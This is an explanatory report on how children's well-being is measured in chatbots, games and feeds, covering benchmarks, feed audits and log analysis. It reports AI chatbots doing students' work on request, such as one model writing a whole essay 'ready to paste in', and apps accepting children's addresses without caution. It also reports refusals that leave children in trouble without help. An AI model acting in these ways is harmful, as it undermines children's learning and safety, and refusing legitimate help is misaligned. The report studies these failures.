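| Identities | Children explore and express facets of themselves and others | Helps a child invent a character without steering towards a stereotype |

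The toolbox is for online game designers. It has four parts: answers to common questions, a business case for executives, posters, and a deck of cards describing game features that can support well-being. Designers from 35 gaming companies in 15 countries helped develop it. A team picks the dimensions that matter for its game, looks up suitable features, tests a prototype, preferably with children, and refines it. The business case is meant to link children's well-being to brand trust and user engagement, so a company could adopt the toolbox and still judge its success by engagement.

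The framework is a design aid, not a test, and UNICEF warns on its poster of the framework against treating the dimensions as a checklist. Safety is mandatory and inclusion is fundamental, but a game may concentrate on one or a few of the other dimensions as long as it harms none. Minimum scores, with extra credit for the dimensions a product targets, would fit this advice better than an average, which would lower a maths tutor's score for doing little for identities.

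The Alan Turing Institute's *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (2025) applied the framework to chatbots and image generators. The institute surveyed 780 children aged 8 to 12, their parents and 1,001 teachers, mainly in the UK. It also held three days of workshops with 40 children aged 9 to 11 at two Scottish state schools. In the survey, 22 per cent of the children had used generative AI. Of the teachers who knew their pupils used it for schoolwork, 57 per cent said these pupils handed in AI-generated work as their own.

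The researchers used RITEC-8 to analyse the workshops and did not score any product, but their findings could supply test scenarios. For example, children of colour were often frustrated or upset when the tools did not produce images that represented them. A tester could check for this by describing a child and seeing whether the picture matches. The children also worried about AI's effects on the environment and about telling real content from generated content. The institute reports these concerns alongside the eight dimensions, and a test suite built only from RITEC-8 could easily omit them.

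### Turning competence into a score

UNICEF defines competence in terms of how children see their own abilities. A chatbot that writes a girl's essay and praises her for it might raise her sense of ability as much as one that teaches her to write. Testing whether the chatbot helps her reach the answer herself shifts the construct from perceived ability to actual skill. That change is defensible because developing capacities is one of Raghavan and Alexandrova's two conditions for well-being, but a company that reports the result as "competence" should say which one it tested.

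In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) carried out the remaining steps for 809 behaviours. The team, led from the MIT Media Lab, gathered criteria from 26 benchmarks, some already in use and others newly submitted by experts. A language model rewrote the criteria as behaviours a reader could spot in a conversation, and the team's own experts revised, merged or removed the drafts.

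A model passes a positive metric when it shows a desirable behaviour and a negative metric when it avoids an undesirable one. For learning, guiding a student's reasoning towards an independent solution is desirable, and completing the task without teaching the student is undesirable. A model that asks a good question in its first reply but hands over the solution in its third may pass the positive metric and fail the negative one. A model that refuses to discuss homework at all gets the opposite result.

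The next part of an ImpactBench test is the scenario, which specifies who the user is, what they want, a hidden aim of provoking a failure, and a few moves, called anchors, that the user must make at set points. For example, the user might be a 13-year-old who is stuck on the equation 3x + 5 = 20 and wants to finish her worksheet. In her third message, she must say that the bus leaves in five minutes and she just needs the answer. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays the user for up to six turns and adapts to the replies. Anchors make the conversations more alike. When the team repeated conversations, the runs differed on whether they covered the scenario's objectives in 6.1 per cent of comparisons with anchors and 18.9 per cent without them.

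An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, then reads the conversation and a definition of the behaviour, and decides whether the behaviour occurred. The judge isn't told whether the behaviour counts as good or bad. The definition has to settle borderline cases, such as a chatbot that works through every line, arrives at x = 5 and asks whether that makes sense. A strict rule would require the child to do at least one step before the chatbot gives the answer. ImpactBench has a similar rule for a learner who can't choose between two courses. The model must invite the learner to weigh the options, not just write the comparison for them.

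Strict rules also cause some good replies to fail the test. A girl who has already solved the equation and wants to check her result gains nothing from a leading question, so the scenario has to state what she has tried.

Experts disagree about this kind of behaviour more than about most. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked 19 outside experts to rate sampled conversations. On four metrics where several experts rated the same conversations, pairs of experts agreed between 44.4 and 73.3 per cent of the time, and agreement was lowest for scaffolded learning, the metric closest to the homework example. The LLM judge matched the majority of experts in 83.3 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667. That is what the formula gives if chance alone would produce agreement half the time:

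kappa = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.667

Errors of this size distort the scores even when they are evenly spread. Suppose the judge is wrong in one case out of six in both directions, and a model truly passes in a share p of conversations. Its score will be

score = 5/6 × p + 1/6 × (1 − p) = 1/6 + 2/3 × p

True pass rates of 90 and 30 per cent would then appear as 77 and 37 per cent, shrinking the gap from 60 points to 40. A model that failed every test would still score about 17 per cent. A company that sets a pass mark for release needs to know the judge's error rate for the behaviour being tested, because the average over a mixed sample may not apply.

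### What ImpactBench found

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues wrote three scenarios for each behaviour, each in one version for teenagers aged 13 to 17 and one for adults. That makes 4,854 conversations per model, or 48,540 for the ten models tested. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1 per cent. They differed much more in how often they avoided undesirable behaviour (29.8 to 68.4 per cent) than in how often they showed desirable behaviour (59.2 to 75.1 per cent).

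Learning and skill development had the worst results of the 14 areas, with 45.9 per cent for desirable behaviour and 16.3 per cent for avoiding undesirable behaviour. If the judge's error rate were one in six here too, a model that did the student's work every time would score about 16.3 per cent on avoidance. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a university student for ideas for a psychology paper, but when the student pressed, it wrote the thesis, the outline and the whole essay, which it called "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations, so a test of academic honesty that checked only for fake sources would have passed it.

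Some extreme scores may be due more to the test than to the models. No model passed a single conversation on seven undesirable behaviours that involve intruding on a user's planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the scoring rules before they attribute this to the models. Even if the rules are sound, a metric that every product fails can't help anyone choose between products.

The overall ranking also depends on the weights. ImpactBench's main results count every conversation equally, which gives large benchmarks more influence. One of them, a Stanford list of chatbot harms, supplies 109 of the 349 negative metrics, or 31 per cent. If every benchmark counts equally, its share falls to 4 per cent, the same as a benchmark with one negative metric. The table shows how often the five best models avoided undesirable behaviour under each method.

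| Model | Equal weight for conversations | Equal weight for benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

Second, third and fourth place are within a point of each other when benchmarks count equally, so a buyer should treat them as a tie. Both methods give the same order for desirable behaviour, although Terra's tiny lead over Luna reverses if either of two large benchmarks is removed.

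In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also reported that rankings shifted with the age of the simulated user. On average, the models avoided undesirable behaviour 2.7 points more often with teenagers than with adults. But they were 26.7 points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try for themselves, almost exactly the behaviour in the homework example. This result is uncertain because each behaviour was tested in only 30 teenage conversations, three for each of the ten models, so 26.7 points amounts to eight conversations. An average for all users would hide such a difference, and a company would need many more scenarios to establish it.

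None of these figures measures how often children encounter the behaviour in ordinary use. The simulated users are instructed to keep pushing, and the team's own reviewers saw significant or extreme pressure in 70.9 per cent of the conversations they sampled. A failure rate under pressure is useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but multiplying it by the number of young users would not give the number of children affected.

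### Benchmarks built for children

ImpactBench starts at age 13, and its teenage scenarios are adapted from general ones. Other benchmarks concentrate on minors. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and ChildSafe, the benchmark in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025), compare replies to children of different ages. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also includes requests from people who want to harm a child. KORA, an open-source project, has tested both models on their own (Herlin, *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*) and finished products (KORA, *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*).

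| Benchmark | What it scores | Who set the standard | How it simulates children | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SproutBench | Six qualities from 0 to 5, including safety, emotional support, educational value and interactivity | Researchers, with child psychologists as reviewers | Language models write single messages for ages 0–6, 7–12 and 13–18 | 1,283 prompts, 47 models |
| ChildSafe | Nine dimensions, averaged with different weights for each age | Researchers, from published work on child development and online risk | A language model with limits on vocabulary and message length plays four age groups from 6 to 17 | 1,200 interactions, 4 models |
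| KORA (apps) | 26 risks, each conversation scored 0, 1 or 2, plus 22 checks of the app's design | KORA's own list of risks, with expert validation of the scenarios | A language model chats as a child aged 10–12 or 13–17 | 1,144 conversations, 11 apps |
| CAREBench | Share of unacceptable replies in twelve areas of risk, four of them about children as users | 30 parents, a clinical psychologist and a child-protection practitioner | Language models write single messages, and specialists review some for realism | 500 prompts, 7 models |

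Scores for education depend heavily on which behaviour a benchmark counts. On ChildSafe, all four models scored between 0.94 and 0.96 out of 1 for educational impact, their best dimension. In KORA's model tests, the average was 16 per cent for academic dishonesty and 14 per cent for "cognitive atrophy". The benchmarks tested different models on different scales, but that hardly explains such a large gap. Murali and colleagues interpret the ChildSafe scores as a sign of factual accuracy, whereas KORA criticises an app for walking a stressed child through the answers during a live exam. A clear, correct solution to 3x + 5 = 20 could therefore do very well on ChildSafe and fail on ImpactBench. A company could advertise a good result on either benchmark as evidence that its chatbot is good for learning.

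Simulated children are another weak point. Murali and colleagues compared their youngest and oldest simulated users with recordings of real young people and found no statistically significant difference in sentence length, variety of words or complexity of grammar. This does not show that the two are alike, because a test can miss a real difference if the sample is small. The team claims only that its simulated users are plausible. Even a perfect imitation of children's grammar would not show what children ask, when they give up or how much they believe.

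*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) instead bases its 500 prompts on online discussions in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described what children had asked. The prompts are worded to suit ages 7 to 11. Using these discussions gives better evidence that children ask such things, but a language model still plays the child in the benchmark's longer conversations.

Parents, clinicians and researchers decide what counts as a good reply in these benchmarks, and they don't always agree. When a second CAREBench parent re-rated the replies to 30 prompts, the two parents agreed in 78 per cent of cases (kappa 0.525). An LLM judge trained to imitate one parent would often contradict another. It isn't clear who gave the scores in SproutBench, because Xing and colleagues name a language model in one place and child psychologists in another.

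The same model can also behave differently in different products. KORA tested each model twice, once as it was and once after telling it that the user was a child of a certain age. Every model improved when told, by 26 points on average, so a model's behaviour depends a good deal on whether the app knows the user's age and passes it on. ImpactBench does not capture differences between products because it tested models through their programming interfaces, without the memory, filters and instructions that a finished product may add.

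KORA therefore also tests apps through the screens that children use, in their default settings, as does the Youth AI Safety Institute in its product ratings. Across KORA's 11 apps, 47 per cent of conversations failed. Ten of the apps accepted a child's full name, address and school routine without cautioning the child, and the privacy settings and parental controls generally looked safer than the conversations. This kind of test is more relevant to a release decision than a score for the underlying model. However, KORA's test is small, with only four conversations per risk for each app, so one unlucky conversation determines a quarter of an app's result on that risk.

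### Auditing a feed

A recommender system produces a feed instead of a conversation, so testers examine what appears in the feed. In a typical audit, researchers open accounts with a stated age and use them to watch, like and search as a child might. They record the videos the platform recommends and sort them into categories, such as harmful or suitable for children. If two groups of accounts differ only in stated age or behaviour, a consistent difference between their feeds must come from how the platform responds to that age or behaviour.

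Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues (2025), in *#BigTech @Minors*, studied accounts that behaved like children but gave a false age. YouTube, Instagram and TikTok adjusted their recommendations after a single session. Accounts that behaved like 8-year-olds received almost seven times as much child-directed content as those that behaved like 16-year-olds. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), which reuses audit data that Hilbert's team published in 2023, reports that the work covered 396 profiles in 12 experimental conditions, with 20 recommended items per profile (7,920 in total). The platforms' software already responds to age-related differences in behaviour, which undermines the excuse that a platform can't protect children who lie about their age.

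A stated age doesn't guarantee protection either. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,000 videos that the same three platforms recommended to simulated users aged 13 and 18, who either scrolled passively or searched first. According to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), an earlier version of the study found that accounts registered as 13-year-olds encountered harmful videos more often and sooner than older accounts.

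In a feed audit, the accounts' scripts matter as much as the simulated child does in a chatbot test, because a feed depends on what the account does. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), an audit of the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, based its accounts' behaviour partly on a survey of 683 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Depending on the group, 55 to 70 per cent of the adolescents liked videos and 38 to 51 per cent followed accounts.

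These audits measure exposure, mostly to harmful videos. The same method could test whether a product supports a child's competence. An auditor could use an account to watch three beginner's guitar lessons, then count how many of the next 100 videos teach the next step and how many merely show famous guitarists. Deciding that the lessons are better for the child is a value judgement, and much more contestable than deciding that a video about self-harm is bad for her.

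### When refusal counts as safe

Many child-safety tests, including CAREBench, count refusal as safe. In CAREBench, an acceptable reply recognises the risk and either refuses, calms the situation or directs the user elsewhere. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues deliberately leave testing for excessive refusal to other benchmarks.

The 19 practitioners in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, a study led by Microsoft researchers, often saw a chatbot's refusal to help as harmful. Each read two or three invented messages from young people in trouble, with two real chatbot replies to each message, and said whether each reply would leave the child better off, worse off or about the same. One described refusal as "a missed opportunity". Another said that if a child who has always felt alone finally asks for help and gets none, they may conclude that asking is pointless.

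A reply can be harmful even if it contains nothing forbidden. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot suggested gifts without mentioning the age difference. The researchers call this a gap between surface-level safety, which means avoiding prohibited content, and practical safety, which depends on whether the reply is likely to improve the child's situation.

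Sending a child to an adult isn't always right. In KORA's model tests, the models that more often suggested a parent, teacher or other trusted adult had higher safety scores, and how often they did so accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in scores between models. The practitioners also wanted chatbots to lead children to human help, but warned that a parent may be the source of the problem, for example when a child has no food because of a parent's addiction. A test that gave credit for every mention of a trusted adult would reward bad advice in such cases.

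The practitioners' alternative is to score whether a reply would leave the child better or worse off. This measures well-being more directly than counting refusals does, but it is harder to apply consistently. In one scenario, a chatbot told a child to talk to her mother. One practitioner thought this could be very dangerous, and another approved. All the practitioners worked in the United States, and they judged single replies to invented messages. Their answers are informed predictions, which nobody checked by following up real children.

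Homework raises a milder version of the same problem. A chatbot that refuses to discuss 3x + 5 = 20 passes the negative metric because it never supplies the answer, but the girl learns nothing from it. The positive metric detects this failure, which is a good reason to report the two separately.

### From behaviour to outcomes

All of these tests score a product's behaviour without measuring its effect on the child. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that passing a test of support for users' agency does not show that a model makes anyone more independent, healthier or better at learning. KORA likewise calls a low score "a risk, not proof of harm". The problem extends beyond benchmarks. In its review of 100 studies, *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* found that researchers had evaluated few of the proposed safeguards for young people, and that the evaluations often measured technical performance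 rather than protection from harm.

Developers of the homework chatbot would first need evidence on whether the behaviour in the test also occurs with real children, who may be less persistent than a simulated user and more easily bored. A version that passes the test 75 per cent of the time instead of 45 per cent has improved by 30 percentage points. If a fifth of real conversations involve a child who is stuck on a problem, and the test perfectly predicts the chatbot's behaviour in those conversations, the behaviour changes in only 6 per cent of all conversations. Some children will also get impatient with the questions and take the worksheet to another chatbot.

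To find out whether the behaviour helps, developers could randomly assign children to two versions that differ only in how readily they give answers. Some weeks later, they would test the children on similar problems without a chatbot and ask them how capable they feel. They need both measures because children who struggle through the steps might learn more but feel less able. The product would then do well on skill but badly on competence as UNICEF defines it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite research suggesting that unguided use of AI can reduce learning and that prompting users to reason can improve their judgement, so there is already some evidence for this behaviour.

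The benchmark is a reliable proxy only if, across several versions, larger gains on it tend to go with larger gains for children, which one successful trial can't show. Suppose three new versions raise the benchmark score by 10, 20 and 30 points. If children's unaided test results rise by 1, 2 and 3 points respectively, the benchmark is useful for judging the next version. If those results instead change by 2, 0 and −1 points, the version with the highest benchmark score would leave children worse off than the one with the lowest.

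How much of this evidence a company needs depends on the behaviour and the decision. A company shouldn't wait for a trial before blocking a chatbot that tells a suicidal child where to find a high bridge. It does need a trial to claim that a new version builds competence, because behaviour that seems helpful may have no effect or an unwelcome one. Developers already act on the scores alone. KORA describes an app team that switched to another model provider after seeing the benchmark results, then rewrote its instructions to the model and ran the benchmark again to confirm the improvement. The team used the same score to choose between products and to optimise its own.

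## Can a child's well-being be inferred from logged interactions?

Companies keep records of what real children type, watch and click, which might show how those children are doing in a way that simulated conversations cannot. If a company could infer well-being from these records, it could monitor millions of children every day without asking them anything. Such inference is difficult because the records cover only fragments of behaviour on one service, while well-being scales cover a child's whole life.

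### One log entry, several explanations

Suppose a chatbot's log shows that a 14-year-old sent 85 messages between 11.40 p.m. and 1.10 a.m. She may have been too unhappy to sleep, or she may have been at a sleepover, writing a silly play with two friends. The times and the message count would be the same in both cases. The text of the messages would rule out some explanations, but a conversation full of sad messages can still leave a child feeling better, and the log usually ends before anyone knows whether it did. The log would also contain nothing about a terrible week that she discussed only with her brother, whereas KIDSCREEN's questions cover the whole week.

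Well-being is harder to infer from logs of general-purpose chatbots because children use them for so many things. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, notes that a young person can get homework help, rehearse a talk with a friend and look for comfort in a single thread. The experts she consulted describe adolescent well-being as a capacity that includes tolerating frustration and learning from other people's sometimes raw feedback. A chatbot that always agreed with a teenager could weaken that capacity even while her messages stayed cheerful and she came back every day.

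The same total screen time can reflect different behaviour. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) gives the example of 60 one-minute sessions in different apps, which add up to the same hour as one long session. A teenager who constantly checks notifications can have a low total. Anyone comparing logs with well-being therefore first has to choose which of many quantities to extract, and that choice can change the result.

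Logs also tend to omit why the product acted as it did. *Toward Personalized Social Robots for Child Well-being* (Huang, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that keep children company in hospital. If a robot mainly comforts the most anxious children, they will look worse afterwards than the rest, even if the comfort helped. For example, if anxious children drop from 8 to 6 on a ten-point anxiety scale after the robot comforts them, while calm children stay at 3 without being comforted, someone who sees only the final scores will compare 6 with 3 and conclude that comforting failed. Huang and colleagues want the robot to record at the time why it chose each action, so that analysts can compare comforted children with equally anxious children who were not comforted. They add that more data of the same kind would not solve the problem. The same problem arises with a chatbot that offers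 breathing exercises mostly to users who sound upset.

### How well do logs and answers agree?

People's estimates of their own media use match logs poorly. A 2021 meta-analysis by Parry, Davidson and colleagues, cited in *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts* (2026), pooled 106 comparisons and found an average correlation of about 0.38. For questionnaires on "problematic" use, the correlation with logged use was about 0.25. Logs are clearly the better source for minutes of use. The correlation for problematic use is harder to interpret, because feeling unable to stop is different from spending many minutes, and the two would differ even if people remembered their use perfectly.

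A log of how much a feed changed can conflict with a survey of how much control users felt they had, even when both are accurate. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which fake controls made users more satisfied without changing anything, and other research in which users didn't notice the large effects of working controls.

Studies that compare logged use with well-being have mostly found weak or uneven links. Vuorre and colleagues (2022) obtained six weeks of play records for 38,935 adult players from seven game publishers, surveyed the players three times, and found little or no evidence that time spent playing affected well-being. *Lonely Individuals Show Distinct Patterns of Social Media Engagement* (2025) combined six months of German browsing records with repeated surveys. Social media use was associated with loneliness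 but general screen time was not, and the pattern varied by device, platform and person. The study measured duration and timing precisely but did not examine what people saw or wrote. According to *Beyond Screen Time*, reviews of long-term studies of adolescents have found the causal effects of social media on mental health to be very small or confounded.

*Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (2025), by a team at Google Research, reports a correlation of 0.92 between average smile intensity, captured while people used their phones, and national survey data on happiness across the week. Because both measures are averages, they will rise and fall together if most people are happier and smile more at weekends, whether or not the people who smile most are the happiest. The result therefore supports using smiles to study the mood of a population, but not to judge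 an individual teenager's well-being from her face. The team also found no significant link between smiling and smartphone use.

### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Suppose a company finds that late-night use has a correlation of −0.3 with children's KIDSCREEN scores, so that children who chat more at night tend to score lower. That would be a respectable result in this field. The share of the variation in scores that the log accounts for is the square of the correlation:

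share explained = (−0.3)² = 0.09, or 9 per cent

The other 91 per cent comes from everything else in the children's lives and, to a lesser extent, from noise in the questionnaire. If the log were perfectly reliable and KIDSCREEN had a reliability of 0.70, the correlation with children's true scores would be 0.3/√0.70 in size, or about 0.36, and the share explained would rise only to 13 per cent.

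For an individual child, such a proxy hardly helps. A company that knew nothing about a child would guess KIDSCREEN's mean of 50 and typically be wrong by 10 points. With the log, the typical error falls to

10 × √(1 − 0.09) ≈ 9.5

If late-night use correlates at −0.3 with a well-being score that has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a child whose late-night use is two standard deviations above average has a predicted score of 50 − 0.3 × 2 × 10 = 44. But 95 per cent of such children would score between about 25 and 63, so many of them are doing better than the average child.

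Identifying a high-risk group works somewhat better. If both measures follow a normal distribution and the company selects the tenth of children with the most late-night use, about 22 per cent of them will be in the lowest tenth for well-being, compared with 10 per cent of children chosen at random. That improvement would help a researcher decide whom to interview, but about 78 per cent of the selected children would still not be in the lowest tenth.

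A proxy can also stop tracking well-being once a product team changes the behaviour it measures. A bedtime reminder might cut late-night use by half a standard deviation. With a correlation of −0.3 between late-night use and well-being, that cut would suggest a gain of 0.15 standard deviations in well-being, or 1.5 KIDSCREEN points. But if children chat at night because they are unhappy, the reminder may shorten the chats without making the children any happier.

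### What OpenAI and MIT found in ChatGPT's logs

Usage time doesn't show what was said in a conversation, so researchers have tried classifiers that read the text. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built 25 of them for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025). Each is a prompt that asks a language model whether a particular sign is present. Five look for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence on the chatbot, and 20 for narrower signs, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

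The team ran these classifiers on more than three million conversations from two groups. The "power users" had ranked among the top 1,000 message senders in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. The others were a random sample of voice users. Neither group was a sample of children or teenagers. An 11-question pop-up survey drew 4,076 replies, but only about 400 respondents held more than 80 per cent of their conversations in English, which the classifiers required.

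Among those 400, people who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers for loneliness, dependence and the other broad themes more often, and their conversations contained more affection and more requests for support. The classifiers therefore detect something that users also report about themselves. But the survey mainly covered how people saw ChatGPT, as a tool or a companion, and not how their lives were going, and someone who considers a chatbot a friend can be content.

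Most power users triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations, while a few triggered them in more than half. An average over all users would hide this small group, which a safety team most needs to know about. Phang and colleagues followed power users over time and found that rates stayed flat or fell for most and rose for a few. They could not tell from the records whether the chatbot or something else, such as a bereavement, caused a rise.

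The same paper reports a 28-day randomised trial with 981 adults, the largest age group being 31 to 40. Participants filled in established scales, including one for loneliness, so the researchers could compare conversations with well-being scores. People who were lonelier at the start later had more conversations with emotional cues. This is better evidence that text carries information about well-being, but it comes from paid adult volunteers, and teenagers may express loneliness differently or joke about it.

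The two studies show how logs alone can mislead. On the platform, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where the researchers assigned people to voice or text, the classifiers that score the chatbot's own messages fired more often in text than in either voice version. The studies differed in other ways too, but a likely reason is that people on the platform choose voice when they want a more personal conversation. An analyst with only the platform data could easily have attributed the higher rates to the voice feature itself.

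Long conversations can also look emotional when they aren't, because the trial counted a conversation as positive if the classifier flagged any single message. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary messages, a conversation with five messages has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, and one with 50 messages has a 39 per cent chance. Phang and colleagues recognise this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. A company that wanted to know whether long chats are associated with distress would have to do the same.

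### When a classifier raises an alarm

A hypothetical classifier looks for distress in the conversations of 10,000 children, 5 per cent of whom are distressed. It flags 80 per cent of the distressed children (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
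| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 alarms are right, or about 30 per cent. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are 19 times as many children who are not distressed as children who are. With the same classifier, 7 per cent of alarms would be right if 1 per cent of children were distressed, and 67 per cent if 20 per cent were. A classifier that works well on a counselling service can therefore be nearly useless in a homework app. For 90 per cent of alarms to be right at 5 per cent prevalence, with the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.5 per cent.

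Whether 30 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the chatbot asks the child how she is doing, reaching 400 distressed children may justify 950 unnecessary questions. If the company emails her parents, 950 families will get a false report about their child, and some of the 400 true alarms will go to a parent who is causing the distress.

Monitoring is less demanding, since a company doesn't need to know which children are distressed in order to estimate how many are. It can correct the flagged share, 13.5 per cent, for the known error rates:

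prevalence = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05

This correction is accurate only while the error rates stay the same. Suppose a new version of the chatbot is warmer, and children respond by using more emotional language about ordinary things, so specificity falls from 90 to 88 per cent. The classifier now flags 15.4 per cent of children. An analyst who applies the old correction will report that distress has risen from 5 to 7.7 per cent, although no child is worse off. Phang and colleagues note that many of their classifiers score the chatbot's replies, so a change in its personality can alter the results even if users behave exactly as before. A company would have to recheck the error rates after every major update, which requires asking some children how they are.

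### What teenagers told Instagram

In June and July 2021, Instagram's staff asked users directly, in a survey based on what they called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Instagram's parent company, Meta, later publicised some of the results, and lawsuits made more of them public. A slide deck by Instagram (2024), filed as a court exhibit that January, describes the method. The staff asked a random sample of users about problems such as bullying, unwanted nudity and feeling worse because of other people's posts. Each person got five of the 22 questions, chosen at random, and could answer "yes" for the last seven days, "yes" for longer ago, or "no".

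The table gives results for users aged 13 to 15, with examples of what a log might contain in each case. The nudity figure comes from a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). The figure for sexual advances comes from Béjar's account in After Babel, *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram*. The other figures are in Instagram's deck.

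| Experience | Share reporting it, ages 13–15 | Possible trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Saw unwanted nudity | 19% | A view, perhaps a quick scroll past |
| Received unwanted sexual advances in the past week | 13% | A message from a stranger, perhaps a block |
| Felt worse because of others' posts in the past week | 27.4% of girls, 14.6% of boys | Ordinary views, possibly long ones |
| Was a target of bullying in the past week | 14.4% of boys, 8.6% of girls | Comments or messages, perhaps a block |

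None of the traces on the right records what made the experience bad. The questions asked about images users "didn't want to see" and about feeling worse, but logs don't record whether an image was unwanted or how the user felt. After a bad experience, the most common reactions were to block or mute the account and to close Instagram. Blocking is fairly informative, but a log of the app closing doesn't show whether a girl left because she had just received a sexual message or because dinner was ready.

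Meta estimated in its public enforcement report for the third quarter of 2021 that bullying and harassment made up 5 to 6 of every 10,000 views of content on Instagram. That can be consistent with around one young teenager in ten being bullied in a week, because the first figure is a share of views and the second is a share of users. If 5 views in 10,000 show bullying and these are spread evenly, a teenager who sees 500 posts in a week has a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, and one who sees 2,000 has a 63 per cent chance. Meta's estimate also leaves out content that hurts someone without breaking the rules, which was one of the staff's reasons for running the survey. It omits private messages too, where 68.6 per cent of the people who reported recent unwanted advances said they had received them.

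The staff attached logged data to each person's answers, including follower counts, posts, sessions and time spent. The deck gives five tiny correlations between how many "stories" (short-lived posts) people had published that week and how well they knew the account behind a bad experience. The highest is 0.12, for seeing self-harm, or 1.4 per cent of the variance. The other four are below 0.05. The correlations were statistically significant because the sample was large. Some logged measure might still predict bad experiences, but linking the logs to people's answers did not make the logs a substitute for asking.

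According to Claims Journal, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in a deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". The BEEF survey had weaknesses. Age was the last question, so the staff knew it for only the 67.5 per cent of respondents who finished, and teenagers who didn't finish are missing from the table. Two children may also disagree about what counts as bullying. The deck reports that 54.1 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds had at least one bad experience in a week, which is probably too low because each answered only five of the 22 questions. These are good reasons to improve the survey, but not to rely on view counts instead, since view counts don't show whether a child wanted to see something.

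### Asking children and keeping the logs

The cheapest way to combine users' own reports with logged activity is a short survey inside the product. The company asks a random sample of users a question or two and joins the answers to their recent activity. This takes many respondents. Instagram's staff wanted to detect a difference of one percentage point between two groups of users. If 10 per cent of one group and 11 per cent of the other had a given experience, the usual formula requires nearly 15,000 answers per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each person answered only 5 of the 22 questions, so each group would need about 65,000 respondents. A large platform can easily survey that many people, but a start-up with 20,000 young users can't.

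In-app surveys also miss people who are staying away from the app. A child who stays off Instagram for a month after a bad experience won't see the question. Phang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because they offered their survey on ChatGPT's website, while the voice feature they were studying was at first available only on phones. A company can also influence the answers by choosing when to ask, which becomes a serious risk once it has a reason to want high scores.

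A consented panel solves some of these problems. Researchers recruit people who agree to share their logs and answer questionnaires over several weeks or months, and link the two through a code for each person. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), for example, participants began with questionnaires on depression, loneliness, self-control and problematic social media use. After individual phone sessions, they rated how much they regretted the session and how meaningful it was, and each evening they answered questions about stress, sleep and their time with other people. With data like this, a researcher can check whether half an hour on a given app tends to follow a bad day or precede one, and whether people regret it. If the company later wants to use a log measure by itself, it can use the panel data to check how large the measure's errors are.

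Data donation gives researchers access to interaction logs without the company's cooperation. Users download their records from a platform and share them with researchers, ideally after software on their own device has removed names and private details. Researchers can then ask the donors to fill in a well-being scale. But the files contain only what the platform chooses to include, and may contain messages from friends who never agreed to take part.

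Outside researchers may soon have more opportunities to study teenagers' well-being online. In August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit by a coalition of 51 attorneys general, and Scientific American reports that the settlement sets up a foundation for this research. The settlement will also change the logs. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 that only a parent can lift. Heavy users' logged time will then tend to cluster at two hours, and they may spend the rest of the evening on another service. Researchers will need to retest any relation between time spent and well-being that they found in older data.

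### Missing children and private conversations

Panels and data donations depend on consent, usually from a parent as well as the child, and the children who most need attention may be the least likely to join. A teenager who talks to a chatbot about violence at home is unlikely to ask her father to let researchers read the logs. Suppose that 5 per cent of 10,000 children are distressed, and that 10 per cent of the distressed children join a panel but 30 per cent of the others do. The panel will have 50 distressed children and 2,850 others, so its rate of distress will be 1.7 per cent, about a third of the true rate. Researchers could not detect the gap from the panel's data alone. Weighting by age and sex, the usual remedy, would help only to the extent that distress varies with age and sex.

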